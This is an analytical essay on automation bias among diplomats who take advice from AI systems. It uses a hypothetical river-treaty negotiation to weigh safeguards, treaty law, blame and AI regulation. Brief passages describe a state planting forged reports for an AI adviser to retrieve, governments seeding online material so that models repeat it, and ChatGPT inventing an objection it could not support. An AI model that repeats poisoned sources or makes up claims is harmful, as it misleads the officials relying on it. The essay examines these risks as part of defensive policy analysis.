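A negotiator can also ask the AI adviser for information and draw the conclusion herself. In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, participants read summaries of eight calls to a fictitious crisis hotline and decided whether to send medical help or the police. The researchers randomly varied the race and religion of the man in crisis. When a biased AI system recommended what to do, participants' decisions became biased too. When it flagged a risk of violence without recommending a response, they decided much as they did without AI.

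The same adviser could tell the downstream negotiator to "propose 50", or it could point out that the upstream minister has linked water releases to the new dam. With the second kind of help, she might still misjudge the limit, but she would have to work out a number herself, and might then ask when the dam will be full.

Bo and colleagues tested a related design that gave people the reasoning but not the answer. For the jar estimates, the AI's advice stopped before the last step of the calculation. People who received this kind of advice were better at sticking with their own answer when the advice was bad. They also took significantly longer, and on the jars they made less use of good advice by one measure. None of the three designs made people better at telling good advice from bad on the jars, which resemble a negotiator's estimate more than the logic questions do. On the logic questions,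 a fixed sentence reminding people to verify the answer worked best, but Bo and colleagues expect users to learn to ignore it over time.

Software can also prompt users with questions. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) gave 214 people five writing tasks, such as summarising a news article or tidying up the minutes of a council meeting. For each task, an AI system showed its plan and a draft, and three of the five plans contained a planted error. Before giving their final opinion, some participants had to say what assumption lay behind a step in the plan. Others had to pick the most critical step and consider what would happen if it failed. A third group did both, and a control group only clicked "Proceed".

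People who were asked to examine assumptions accepted faulty work less often than people who were asked "what if" questions about possible failures, and they did not find the task more tiring. Combining the two kinds of question brought no further gain. Ghosh and colleagues conclude that questions about assumptions reduced over-reliance the most, but the difference between those questions and no questions was not statistically significant. Their model that adjusts for differences between participants appears to show the opposite, perhaps because of a reversed label, so the result needs to be replicated. Participants rated the "what if" questions as more helpful, although over-reliance was highest with them.

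Humanitarian negotiators have arrived at a similar practice on their own. One told Ma and colleagues that they gave an AI system transcripts and asked which questions they had failed to ask. Another thought that a wrong answer could still be useful because it challenges people's ideas. This practice suits preparation well, but a language model will produce objections to almost anything, including a correct estimate. The negotiator should therefore ask for the best case against both 58 and 50, and judge each case by the documents it cites.

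### A second model or a human dissenter

Two AI models can give better advice than one if they make different mistakes. Suppose each model's estimate of the other side's limit typically misses by 6 units, with no bias toward high or low estimates. If their errors are unrelated, the average of the two estimates typically misses by 6 × √(1/2), or about 4.2 units. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, the average typically misses by 6 × √((1 + 0.8)/2), or about 5.7 units, which is hardly better than one model. If both models' estimates tend to be 5 units too low, their average will also tend to be 5 units too low.

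Different models can lean the same way, as they did in the CSIS benchmark, so asking a second one the same question about the same file is likely to add little. It would be more useful, and take little extra effort, to give the second model only the original documents, not the first model's summary, and ask it which passages contradict a limit of 50.

A colleague can know things that are not in the file. According to Digital Watch, Nandita Balakrishnan of the Special Competitive Studies Project in Washington told the Delhi conference in February 2026 about a mentor who pointed out a ten-year-old piece of data that negated her analysis. She used this as an example of what AI could have found for her, but it also shows that an experienced colleague can find such data without AI.

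Some negotiators already expect dissent. One who works in Japan told Ma and colleagues that agreement among nine out of ten people in a room is still not a consensus, and that a single person's analysis invites doubt. Expecting dissent protects against a false estimate only if the colleagues have not all taken it from the same briefing. In the flight simulations, pairs of students made about as many errors as students working alone. The dissenter should therefore write down an estimate before seeing the adviser's or the lead negotiator's. That may take an officer a day, which a small delegation cannot always spare.

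### Training on failures, and accountability

General instruction about AI was not enough to prevent automation bias among the doctors in the Pakistan trial. Training that lets people see the system fail may do more. Vicente and Matute cite studies in which people who saw an AI make mistakes early on were less inclined to follow it later.

Trainees who see an AI adviser make mistakes may give up on it altogether. According to *Advice from artificial intelligence*, people who have seen an AI adviser make a mistake may prefer human advice even if the AI is usually better. A training academy could reduce this risk by using old negotiations in which the limits are now known, and by mixing cases where the AI's estimate was close with cases where it was far off. Trainees would estimate the limit, see the AI's advice, revise their estimate, and then learn the actual limit. They would practise telling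 good advice from bad, and the academy would have a record of how well they did it.

One such course would probably not be enough for a whole career. Robyn Scott, who runs the training company Apolitical, warned in Delhi about people "sleeping at the wheel", or trusting an AI system too much once it has become very accurate. Officers might need new cases each time the ministry changes its software, since the new version will fail in different places.

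Accountability may keep people attentive between training courses. In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that people who had to answer for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions made fewer errors of omission and commission with an automated aid. The researchers could check accuracy because they knew which decisions were correct, but a ministry cannot check a negotiator's estimate of the other side's secret limit in this way.

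A ministry can instead review how a negotiator reached her estimate, checking whether she wrote down her own figure, opened the adviser's sources and gave a reason for changing her mind. This goes beyond the experiment, which did not test accountability for procedure alone. Pérez-Hernández notes that diplomats put their names on the cables they send, a tradition this review could build on. But an officer who fears blame may follow the adviser because that is easier to defend, or hide that she used it. Reviewers would have to treat a well-reasoned decision to overrule the adviser as good work even if it later proved wrong.

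### Whether the extra work is worth it

One objection to these methods is that they annoy people and slow them down, and Buçinca and colleagues found some support for it. Participants rated designs with forcing steps as more complex than those without, at 2.95 against 2.64 on a five-point scale. They also trusted and liked them slightly less, though those differences could have been due to chance. The people who liked and trusted a design most tended to do worst when its advice was wrong, so a ministry that chose a design by asking staff which they preferred could easily pick a less safe one.

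Delay matters most during the talks. Pérez-Hernández imagines a delegate who opens her phone in a break and finds a summary of a parallel session and a revised draft with the important changes marked. She has perhaps ten minutes, too little time to seal an estimate and hear a colleague's dissent. She can do both before the talks begin, and during breaks use the adviser only to find documents and compare drafts. If it offers a new figure for the other side's limit in the middle of a session, she can keep to her prepared estimate until she has time to check, though this would sometimes mean ignoring a good suggestion.

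The other objection is that checking the AI's answers can take more work than the AI saves. Many of the humanitarian negotiators questioned whether ChatGPT's benefits outweighed the extra work and uncertainty, and some State Department staff found that verifying an answer took longer than doing the task by hand. The meal experiment gives a rough idea of when forcing steps stop helping. Since the AI was right on three quarters of the questions, the averages in the table imply that, when it was right, people answered correctly about 72 per cent of the time without a forcing step and about 67 per cent with one. Forcing steps therefore lowered accuracy by about 5 percentage points when the advice was right and raised it by 19 when it was wrong.

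If those effects stayed the same, forcing would improve overall accuracy only while the adviser was right less than 19 / (19 + 5), or about 79 per cent, of the time. With an adviser that was right 95 per cent of the time, it would lower accuracy by almost 4 points. These figures come from rounded averages in one experiment, and the 5-point loss may be partly chance, so the threshold could be quite different elsewhere. Still, the calculation shows why a ministry should not put a forcing step in front of every answer.

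It also counts all mistakes as equally serious, but in a negotiation they are not. An officer who doubts a correct summary may waste an hour, while a false limit could deprive a state of water for twenty years without anyone noticing. The sensible policy is to reserve the slow steps for the few answers that affect what to offer or accept, and to make the sources of everything else quick to look up.

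### The river negotiation with the safeguards in place

The downstream negotiator could combine these methods in two or three days of preparation. She does not know that the true upstream limit is 60 units a year, and her adviser will estimate it at 50.

The negotiator first reads the original documents, including the embassy cable about the engineers' plans and the full text of the minister's remarks. She writes down 58 as her estimate, 53 to 62 as the range she considers plausible, and the cable as her main reason. The delegation's secretary seals and dates the note, so she cannot later convince herself that her original estimate was 52. A colleague reads the same documents separately and writes 55. If either of them had prepared from an AI summary, the false limit could influence the estimates even at this stage, because they would no longer be independent of the adviser.

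Next she asks the adviser for every passage relevant to the upstream limit, and for the strongest arguments that it is above 55 and that it is below. She asks for a figure only after that. The adviser answers 50 and cites the minister. She opens the source and finds the condition about the dam. The mistake is easiest to catch at this point, where it takes her a minute. If the adviser had drawn on an earlier summary that left out the condition, she would open that summary and could miss the mistake. She could also read the whole sentence and still decide that it supports 50.

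The adviser's figure of 50 is outside her range, so her ministry requires her to explain in writing any move of more than 2 units. She asks what would have to be true for 50 to be the limit. The engineers would have to have dropped their plan, and the minister would have to mean 50 whether or not the dam was full. She finds no evidence for either and lowers her estimate from 58 to 57. Her weight of advice is (57 − 58) / (50 − 58), or 0.125. If she had moved to 52, it would have been 0.75.

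This step works only when her estimate differs from the adviser's. If her sealed estimate had been 51, the adviser's 50 would have seemed to confirm it, and no rule would have required her to explain anything. Her colleague's 55 would then have been the only sign of trouble, and even that would have been missing if he had read the same AI briefing.

At the table she asks when the dam will be full and proposes 50 units until then and 58 afterwards. If the upstream delegates start to discuss the date, she learns that 50 is not a fixed limit. If they instead offer 50 for the whole treaty, she does not treat the offer as evidence for the adviser's figure. Under pressure on the last night, she might forget this and accept the offer, which would waste her preparation.

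The procedure would set the negotiator back if the adviser were right and the true limit were 51. The upstream state would refuse 57, and she would lose some days and perhaps some goodwill before lowering her figure. Unless the refusal ended the talks, she would at least discover her mistake.

Suppose the two states agree on 56 units. Compared with a settlement at 52, her country gains 4 units a year, or 80 over the life of the treaty. Her report lists her sealed estimate of 58, the adviser's 50, her revised 57 and the agreed 56 separately. It labels the adviser's figure an unconfirmed AI estimate, because the next delegation's software might otherwise retrieve 50 as the upstream state's limit. The ministry's review can establish whether she opened the source and gave a reason for the figure she used, but not whether the upstream state would have released another 4 units a year.

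## Who answers for a decision made with AI advice

Another reply to the fourth premise is that the person who decides has reason enough to check the AI's advice, because she will have to answer for the result. Balakrishnan similarly insists that people remain accountable for work they delegate.

Suppose the downstream negotiator skips the safeguards and signs at 50 units because her AI adviser put the upstream limit there, when it was actually 60. She answers to her ministry for following her mandate. If it told her to get at least 45 units and as much more as she could, she followed it. Many mandates are vaguer. In *Disagreement Reduced to Writing*, a course of lectures on treaty law, Klabbers (2025) observes that representatives often have unclear or contradictory instructions, or almost none, and that their personal attitudes then matter a great deal. An AI adviser's suggestions could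 also influence their decisions in such cases.

The minister answers to parliament for his officials' mistakes as well as his own. But if a member of parliament asks whether the treaty was good, the minister will say that the delegation won 5 units more than the country needed.

The state answers to the other state for a decision its delegation made with AI advice. Once the treaty is in force, it binds both states regardless of what happened inside the delegation. Even if the minister resigned over the decision, the country would still receive 50 units a year.

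### Why bad advice rarely undoes a treaty

The *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) governs how states make and get out of written agreements. Under Article 42, a state can challenge a treaty's validity only on the grounds the convention provides, which do not include bad advice.

Under Article 7 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, presidents, prime ministers and foreign ministers can commit a state by virtue of their office. An ambassador can agree the text of a treaty with the host country, but needs further authority to bind her state to it. Other representatives normally need "full powers", a document naming who may act. Consent therefore comes from a person, and it counts however that person reached the decision, including with AI advice.

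Under Article 47, a state cannot undo a treaty because its representative ignored instructions limiting her authority, unless it told the other negotiating states about the limit beforehand. A ministry will rarely do this, because announcing "our delegate may not accept less than 52 units" would reveal its reservation point. In *Draft Articles on the Law of Treaties*, the UN's International Law Commission (1966) noted that states had seldom tried to disown a representative over undisclosed limits.

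The drafters relied more on ratification, the later step by which a state confirms that it accepts a treaty. They saw it as a chance for governments to reflect fully before committing themselves. A ministry that discovers the mistake between signature and ratification can refuse to go ahead. Ratification is the best check treaty law offers, but it depends on the reviewers knowing something the negotiator did not. If they work from her report, which gives the upstream limit as 50, they will probably approve the treaty.

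After ratification, the most relevant ground for invalidating a state's consent is error. Article 48 lets a state invoke an error about a fact or situation that it assumed to exist when the treaty was concluded, if that assumption was an essential basis of its consent. The state loses this right if its own conduct contributed to the error, or if the circumstances were enough to alert it to a possible error.

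Almost all the recorded cases of states pleading error concern geography, and most of those concern maps. In the dispute between Cambodia and Thailand over the temple of Preah Vihear, the agreed border followed a watershed, but a map drawn by French officers put it elsewhere, and Thailand had accepted the map. In 1962 the International Court of Justice held that a state cannot plead an error that it helped to cause, could have avoided or had reason to suspect. A government that adopts an AI system's figure without checking it is in a similar position to one that adopts another country's map.

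The Commission thought the Court's wording too strict and left out the words "or could have avoided it", because they would have allowed hardly any pleas of error to succeed. A state whose negotiator could have caught the adviser's mistake therefore does not automatically lose its plea. But a tribunal might still find that her ministry contributed to the error by giving her untested software, or that a standard warning on the screen was enough to alert her.

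Article 49 covers fraud, but only by another negotiating state. An accidental software error is not fraud, and neither is a false claim by the company that sold the software, unless the other state was behind it. The Commission took fraud to include "any false statements, misrepresentations or other deceitful proceedings" that induce consent. Read literally, this wording would cover a delegate's false claim that her parliament will never ratify a clause, a familiar bargaining tactic. The Commission left the exact scope to practice and the courts.

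The case for fraud would be stronger if the upstream state had planted forged engineering reports where the adviser would retrieve them. The downstream state would have to prove who planted the forgeries and that they led it to sign. *Large Language Models and International Law* discusses a milder tactic, in which governments fill the internet with material that supports their views so that models will repeat it. It would be hard to call this fraud if the material were true or merely one-sided.

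Klabbers writes that states rarely claim that a treaty is invalid. He quotes Anthony Aust, a former British Foreign Office lawyer, who recalled a single case in more than 35 years of practice in which a state suggested that an existing treaty might be invalid.

### The river treaty in court

The downstream state would have a weak case over the 50-unit figure. The upstream state's limit is arguably a fact, but the treaty does not mention it, and the downstream state receives the 50 units it agreed to. Every negotiator knows that the other side hides its limit, so a tribunal could easily find that the circumstances had put the downstream negotiator on notice.

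Winning might not help her country either. An invalid treaty is void, which would leave the downstream state with no deal, and she needed 45 units to prefer a treaty to no deal. By this measure, the country would lose 5 units for each year without a treaty. If new talks took three years, it would lose 15 units, and a new treaty at 55 would take three more years to make up the loss. The upstream state could object and take the dispute to conciliation, which would add delay. Under Article 45, the downstream state might lose the right to complain if it kept accepting the water after learning the truth.

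A false estimate of the river's flow would make a better case, because the flow is plainly a fact and both states build the treaty on it. Something close to this happened in 1922, when seven American states divided the Colorado River's water on the assumption that it carried 16.4 million acre-feet a year past Lee Ferry in Arizona, according to Eos' *Fixing the Flawed Colorado River Compact*. An acre-foot is about 1,233 cubic metres. The government hydrologist Eugene Clyde La Rue, who had travelled hundreds of miles of the river measuring it, put the flow at 15.0 million.

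La Rue had published a lower estimate in 1916. He tried to arrange a meeting between the two agencies that disagreed, then wrote to Herbert Hoover, who chaired the negotiations. Hoover's office replied with a thank-you note. The higher figure gave the negotiators more water to divide, which made agreement easier. The compact gave 7.5 million acre-feet a year to each half of the basin, and a 1944 treaty promised Mexico another 1.5 million, bringing the total to 16.5 million. By 2022 the 20-year average flow had fallen below 13 million, partly because of a drier climate.

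The compact is an agreement between American states, so the Vienna Convention does not apply to it. Even if it had been a treaty, Article 48 would probably not have let a state escape it, because La Rue's lower estimate had been in print for six years by the signing. A delegation whose AI summary left out a published estimate like this would face the same objection.

The Colorado case also shows that ratification can fail to catch a bad estimate. Kuhn and Fleck, historians of the compact, write in The Revelator that the retired military engineer William Sibert reviewed its allocations for the US Congress in the months before final ratification, and that he too thought the river was smaller than the compact assumed. The reviewers in this case had independent information, and the compact was ratified anyway. No software was involved, so a convenient number can pass every check without AI.

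A state has even less protection when the advice is wrong about the law. If the adviser wrongly told the downstream negotiator that international law entitled the upstream state to half the river, and she conceded for that reason, her country could not rely on Article 48. The Commission limited the article to errors about a "fact or situation" because it thought that admitting errors of law would dangerously weaken treaties, although it accepted that errors of law and fact can be hard to separate.

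In tests described in *Large Language Models and International Law*, ChatGPT said that Australia had objected to Peru's claim to a territorial sea of 200 nautical miles. When asked for evidence, it cited sources on Australia's own twelve-mile sea, and after further questions it said there was no such evidence. The larger risk, according to the article, is that lawyers may come to treat a model's answers as international law itself. A ministry's lawyers would then be a poor check on a delegation that had asked the same model.

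### Who takes the blame

If the treaty stands, somebody may still have to explain it. Some philosophers argue that AI creates a responsibility gap, a harm for which nobody can fairly be blamed. We usually blame people for what they could have foreseen and controlled. The downstream negotiator had no sign that 50 was wrong, her ministry had bought a product that did well in its tests, and the developers could not have foreseen its output about this river. Each has an excuse, and nobody can sensibly blame the software.

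*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes the opposite danger, that one person takes too much of the blame. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish found that in several well-known accidents with automated systems, the public account protected the system at the expense of the nearest human operator, who had only limited control over it. Her cases include the operators of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the pilots of an Air France jet that crashed.

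The usual reply to both arguments is that officials have always answered for the staff work they sign. The American diplomat Mahvash Siddiqui recounts an example in *AI Should Assist, Not Replace, U.S. Diplomats*. When Islamic State seized Iraq's Mosul Dam in 2014, she was the only US science officer in the country, and no army hydrologists were on the ground. She became the senior US commander's adviser on whether the dam might fail, and interpreted its instrument readings with physics and calculus she had not used for years. The commander was responsible for decisions based on technical advice he could not easily check.

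This reply largely closes the responsibility gap in diplomacy, because a minister is politically responsible for a treaty even if nobody was careless. It is less effective against Elish's argument. The commander saw Siddiqui every day and could ask how sure she was, and she had her own reputation to protect. An official can share the blame for bad advice with the colleague who gave it, but the humanitarian negotiators who tried ChatGPT expected to bear all of it themselves.

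How unfair it is to blame the negotiator depends on how much control she had. If she typed the question into a chatbot on her own phone and copied the answer, she has little to complain about. If her ministry's standard briefing form included the AI's estimate and she had only an afternoon to prepare, the officials who designed the form and set the timetable deserve much of the blame, and an inquiry that looked only at who signed the treaty would miss them.

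Both arguments also assume that people discover the harm, but in the river case nobody does. Accountability for visible results could make matters worse in negotiation. The downstream negotiator will have to explain herself to the minister if she demands 58 and the talks collapse, but he will congratulate her if she accepts 50. An officer who mainly wants to avoid blame should prefer the low estimate, so responsibility gives her the least reason to check the advice most likely to lose her country water.

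### Rules that mention automation bias

Legislators have begun to address automation bias in the rules on AI. The best-known example is Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, it requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do and to stay aware of their tendency to over-rely on it. Automation bias is the only cognitive bias the Act names.

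*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) points out that it is hard to define when oversight is effective or when a person recognises her own bias, and that testing for compliance will be complex. Testing for awareness of bias may also be the wrong approach, since the pilots in the false-alarm experiment knew better than to shut down the engine but did so anyway.

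The duty also falls mainly on the system's providers. According to *Automation bias in the AI Act*, this focus on providers neglects design and context as causes of the bias, and the duty will be difficult to enforce. A provider that puts a warning on the screen still has no control over how long a delegation has to read the file.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act will hardly ever apply to a negotiator. The Act excludes systems that governments use exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes, which could cover an AI adviser on border talks. An AI adviser on fishing quotas might fall outside that exclusion, but Article 14 covers only high-risk systems, and the Act's list of high-risk uses includes employment, education and law enforcement but not diplomacy. The list does include software that helps officials examine visa applications, so a foreign ministry could have a duty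 to guard against automation bias when its staff decide on visas but not when they negotiate treaties.

Even the visa rules do not apply yet. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. It delayed the rules for the listed high-risk uses from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, the National Law Review reports.

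In May 2024 the Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation separate from the EU, adopted the first legally binding international treaty on AI. As its full title shows, the convention concerns AI's effects on human rights, democracy and the rule of law (Rotenberg, 2025, *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*). It may not cover AI advice that leads to a bad water treaty, which harms a country without obviously violating any one person's rights. *What the Council of Europe's new treaty tells us* (Javadi) reports that the convention also exempts national-security systems. The convention could matter more in humanitarian talks, where a mistaken concession may lead to deaths, but many of those negotiators work for organisations that are not states.

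Military rules come closer to what a foreign ministry needs. Provision G of the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* urges states to train the people who use military AI or approve its use, so that they can make judgements that suit the context and "mitigate the risk of automation bias". Nearly 60 countries had endorsed the declaration by October 2024, according to Kahn and colleagues. They also quote a provisional UN text of May 2025 on autonomous weapons, which calls for measures to "detect, correct or mitigate, as much as possible, automation bias".

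Neither text is binding, and neither covers a diplomat using a ministry chatbot, though Provision G might apply to an officer who negotiates a ceasefire with the help of military software. Provision G's approach to training is still worth copying, because it makes the state responsible for training the officials who approve a system as well as those who use it. If a ministry copied this, the officials behind its briefing form would also need to understand the software's limits.

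In the United States, federal agencies follow guidance on AI from the White House Office of Management and Budget. Its April 2025 memorandum applied the strictest requirements only to uses that significantly affect people's rights or safety, and it excluded national-security systems. For both reasons, those requirements would usually not cover advice on a treaty offer.

In April 2026, Amy Ritualo, the State Department's acting chief data and AI officer, told an industry event that AI agents would not make foreign policy decisions but could help stress-test policies, according to FedScoop's *State Department eyes agentic AI for taking on ‘high-volume workflows’* (2026). She said the department would follow requirements from the budget office and the National Institute of Standards and Technology, and add its own guardrails. The department was still exploring possible uses for the technology,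 including helping diplomats' families move between postings.

Her position rules out automated negotiation but permits everything in the river case, where the adviser only supplies an estimate. A stress test could steer her in the same way, for example if it indicated that a demand above 50 was likely to fail.

Ritualo also said that employees should understand that the actions and outcomes "are owned by them". Taken alone, this could create the sort of crumple zone that Elish describes. She also promised to monitor what decisions an AI agent makes and why. If the department monitored AI advice too, that would spread the responsibility more fairly. But she was speaking at a conference, and a later official could drop this approach.

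Another approach puts less weight on the individual. *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, a post on an online forum, describes the researcher Ben Green's proposal to replace human oversight with institutional oversight. An institution would have to justify and evaluate its use of an AI system, and a democratic body would have to review and approve it. For a foreign ministry, this could mean showing a parliamentary committee, in closed session, how well the AI adviser estimates limits in old negotiations before any delegation uses it. The committee would judge a measured error rate, which is easier than judging whether one negotiator was careful enough.

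### What to record, and who may read it

This accountability depends on the ministry keeping records of the AI's advice. Nobody can reconstruct the advice later by asking the same question again, because models often give different answers to a repeated question and ministries replace their software long before a twenty-year treaty ends.

| Record | What it could show | Who might read it |
|---|---|---|
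| The negotiator's own estimate, dated before she saw the advice | How far the advice moved her | The head of delegation, at once |
| Her question as she typed it, and the software version | Whether her wording invited the answer | Ministry reviewers, after the signing |
| The documents the adviser retrieved, and which ones she opened | Whether the sources supported the figure | Reviewers and the ministry's lawyers |
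| The answer, and her reason for accepting or rejecting it | Whether she exercised judgement | A parliamentary committee in closed session, and later the archives |

But the other side would want to steal such a file, because it would contain the state's own limit, its estimate of the opponent's limit, and the negotiator's doubts about both. The American codebreakers of 1921 had to piece together Japan's position from telegrams, and a file like this would have given them all of it in one place.

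Siddiqui warns that even unclassified diplomatic records contain patterns that could expose weaknesses if someone collected the records. She is also uneasy about private companies holding them, since a company can be hacked, be sold or change direction. Her concern applies to logs at least as much as to cables.

Deleting the records quickly would protect the secrets but make any later review impossible. The first version of StateChat, for example, wiped each conversation after 24 hours. A reasonable compromise is to keep the full file sealed on the ministry's own classified system and show routine reviewers only whether the negotiator followed the procedure. That would not tell them whether her reasons were good, so they should also read a few complete files each year from negotiations that have ended.

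Officers who expect a reviewer to read the logs of their AI use may stop asking candid questions, such as whether their minister's position makes sense. They could also move to a commercial chatbot, as some State Department staff did when official tools were slow to arrive, and the logs would then miss the riskiest use. The ministry can reduce this danger by promising to use the logs for discipline only in cases of serious misconduct, although a minister under pressure from parliament may find the promise hard to keep.

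The files could also matter in a legal dispute. If the downstream state pleaded error, it might use a log to prove that the false figure was an essential basis of its consent. The same log might also show that the negotiator had opened a document that contradicted the figure, which would defeat the plea because the state had been put on notice. A government's lawyers may therefore prefer to keep no record. But if the upstream state had planted forged reports for the adviser to find, the list of retrieved documents could be the only evidence of the fraud.
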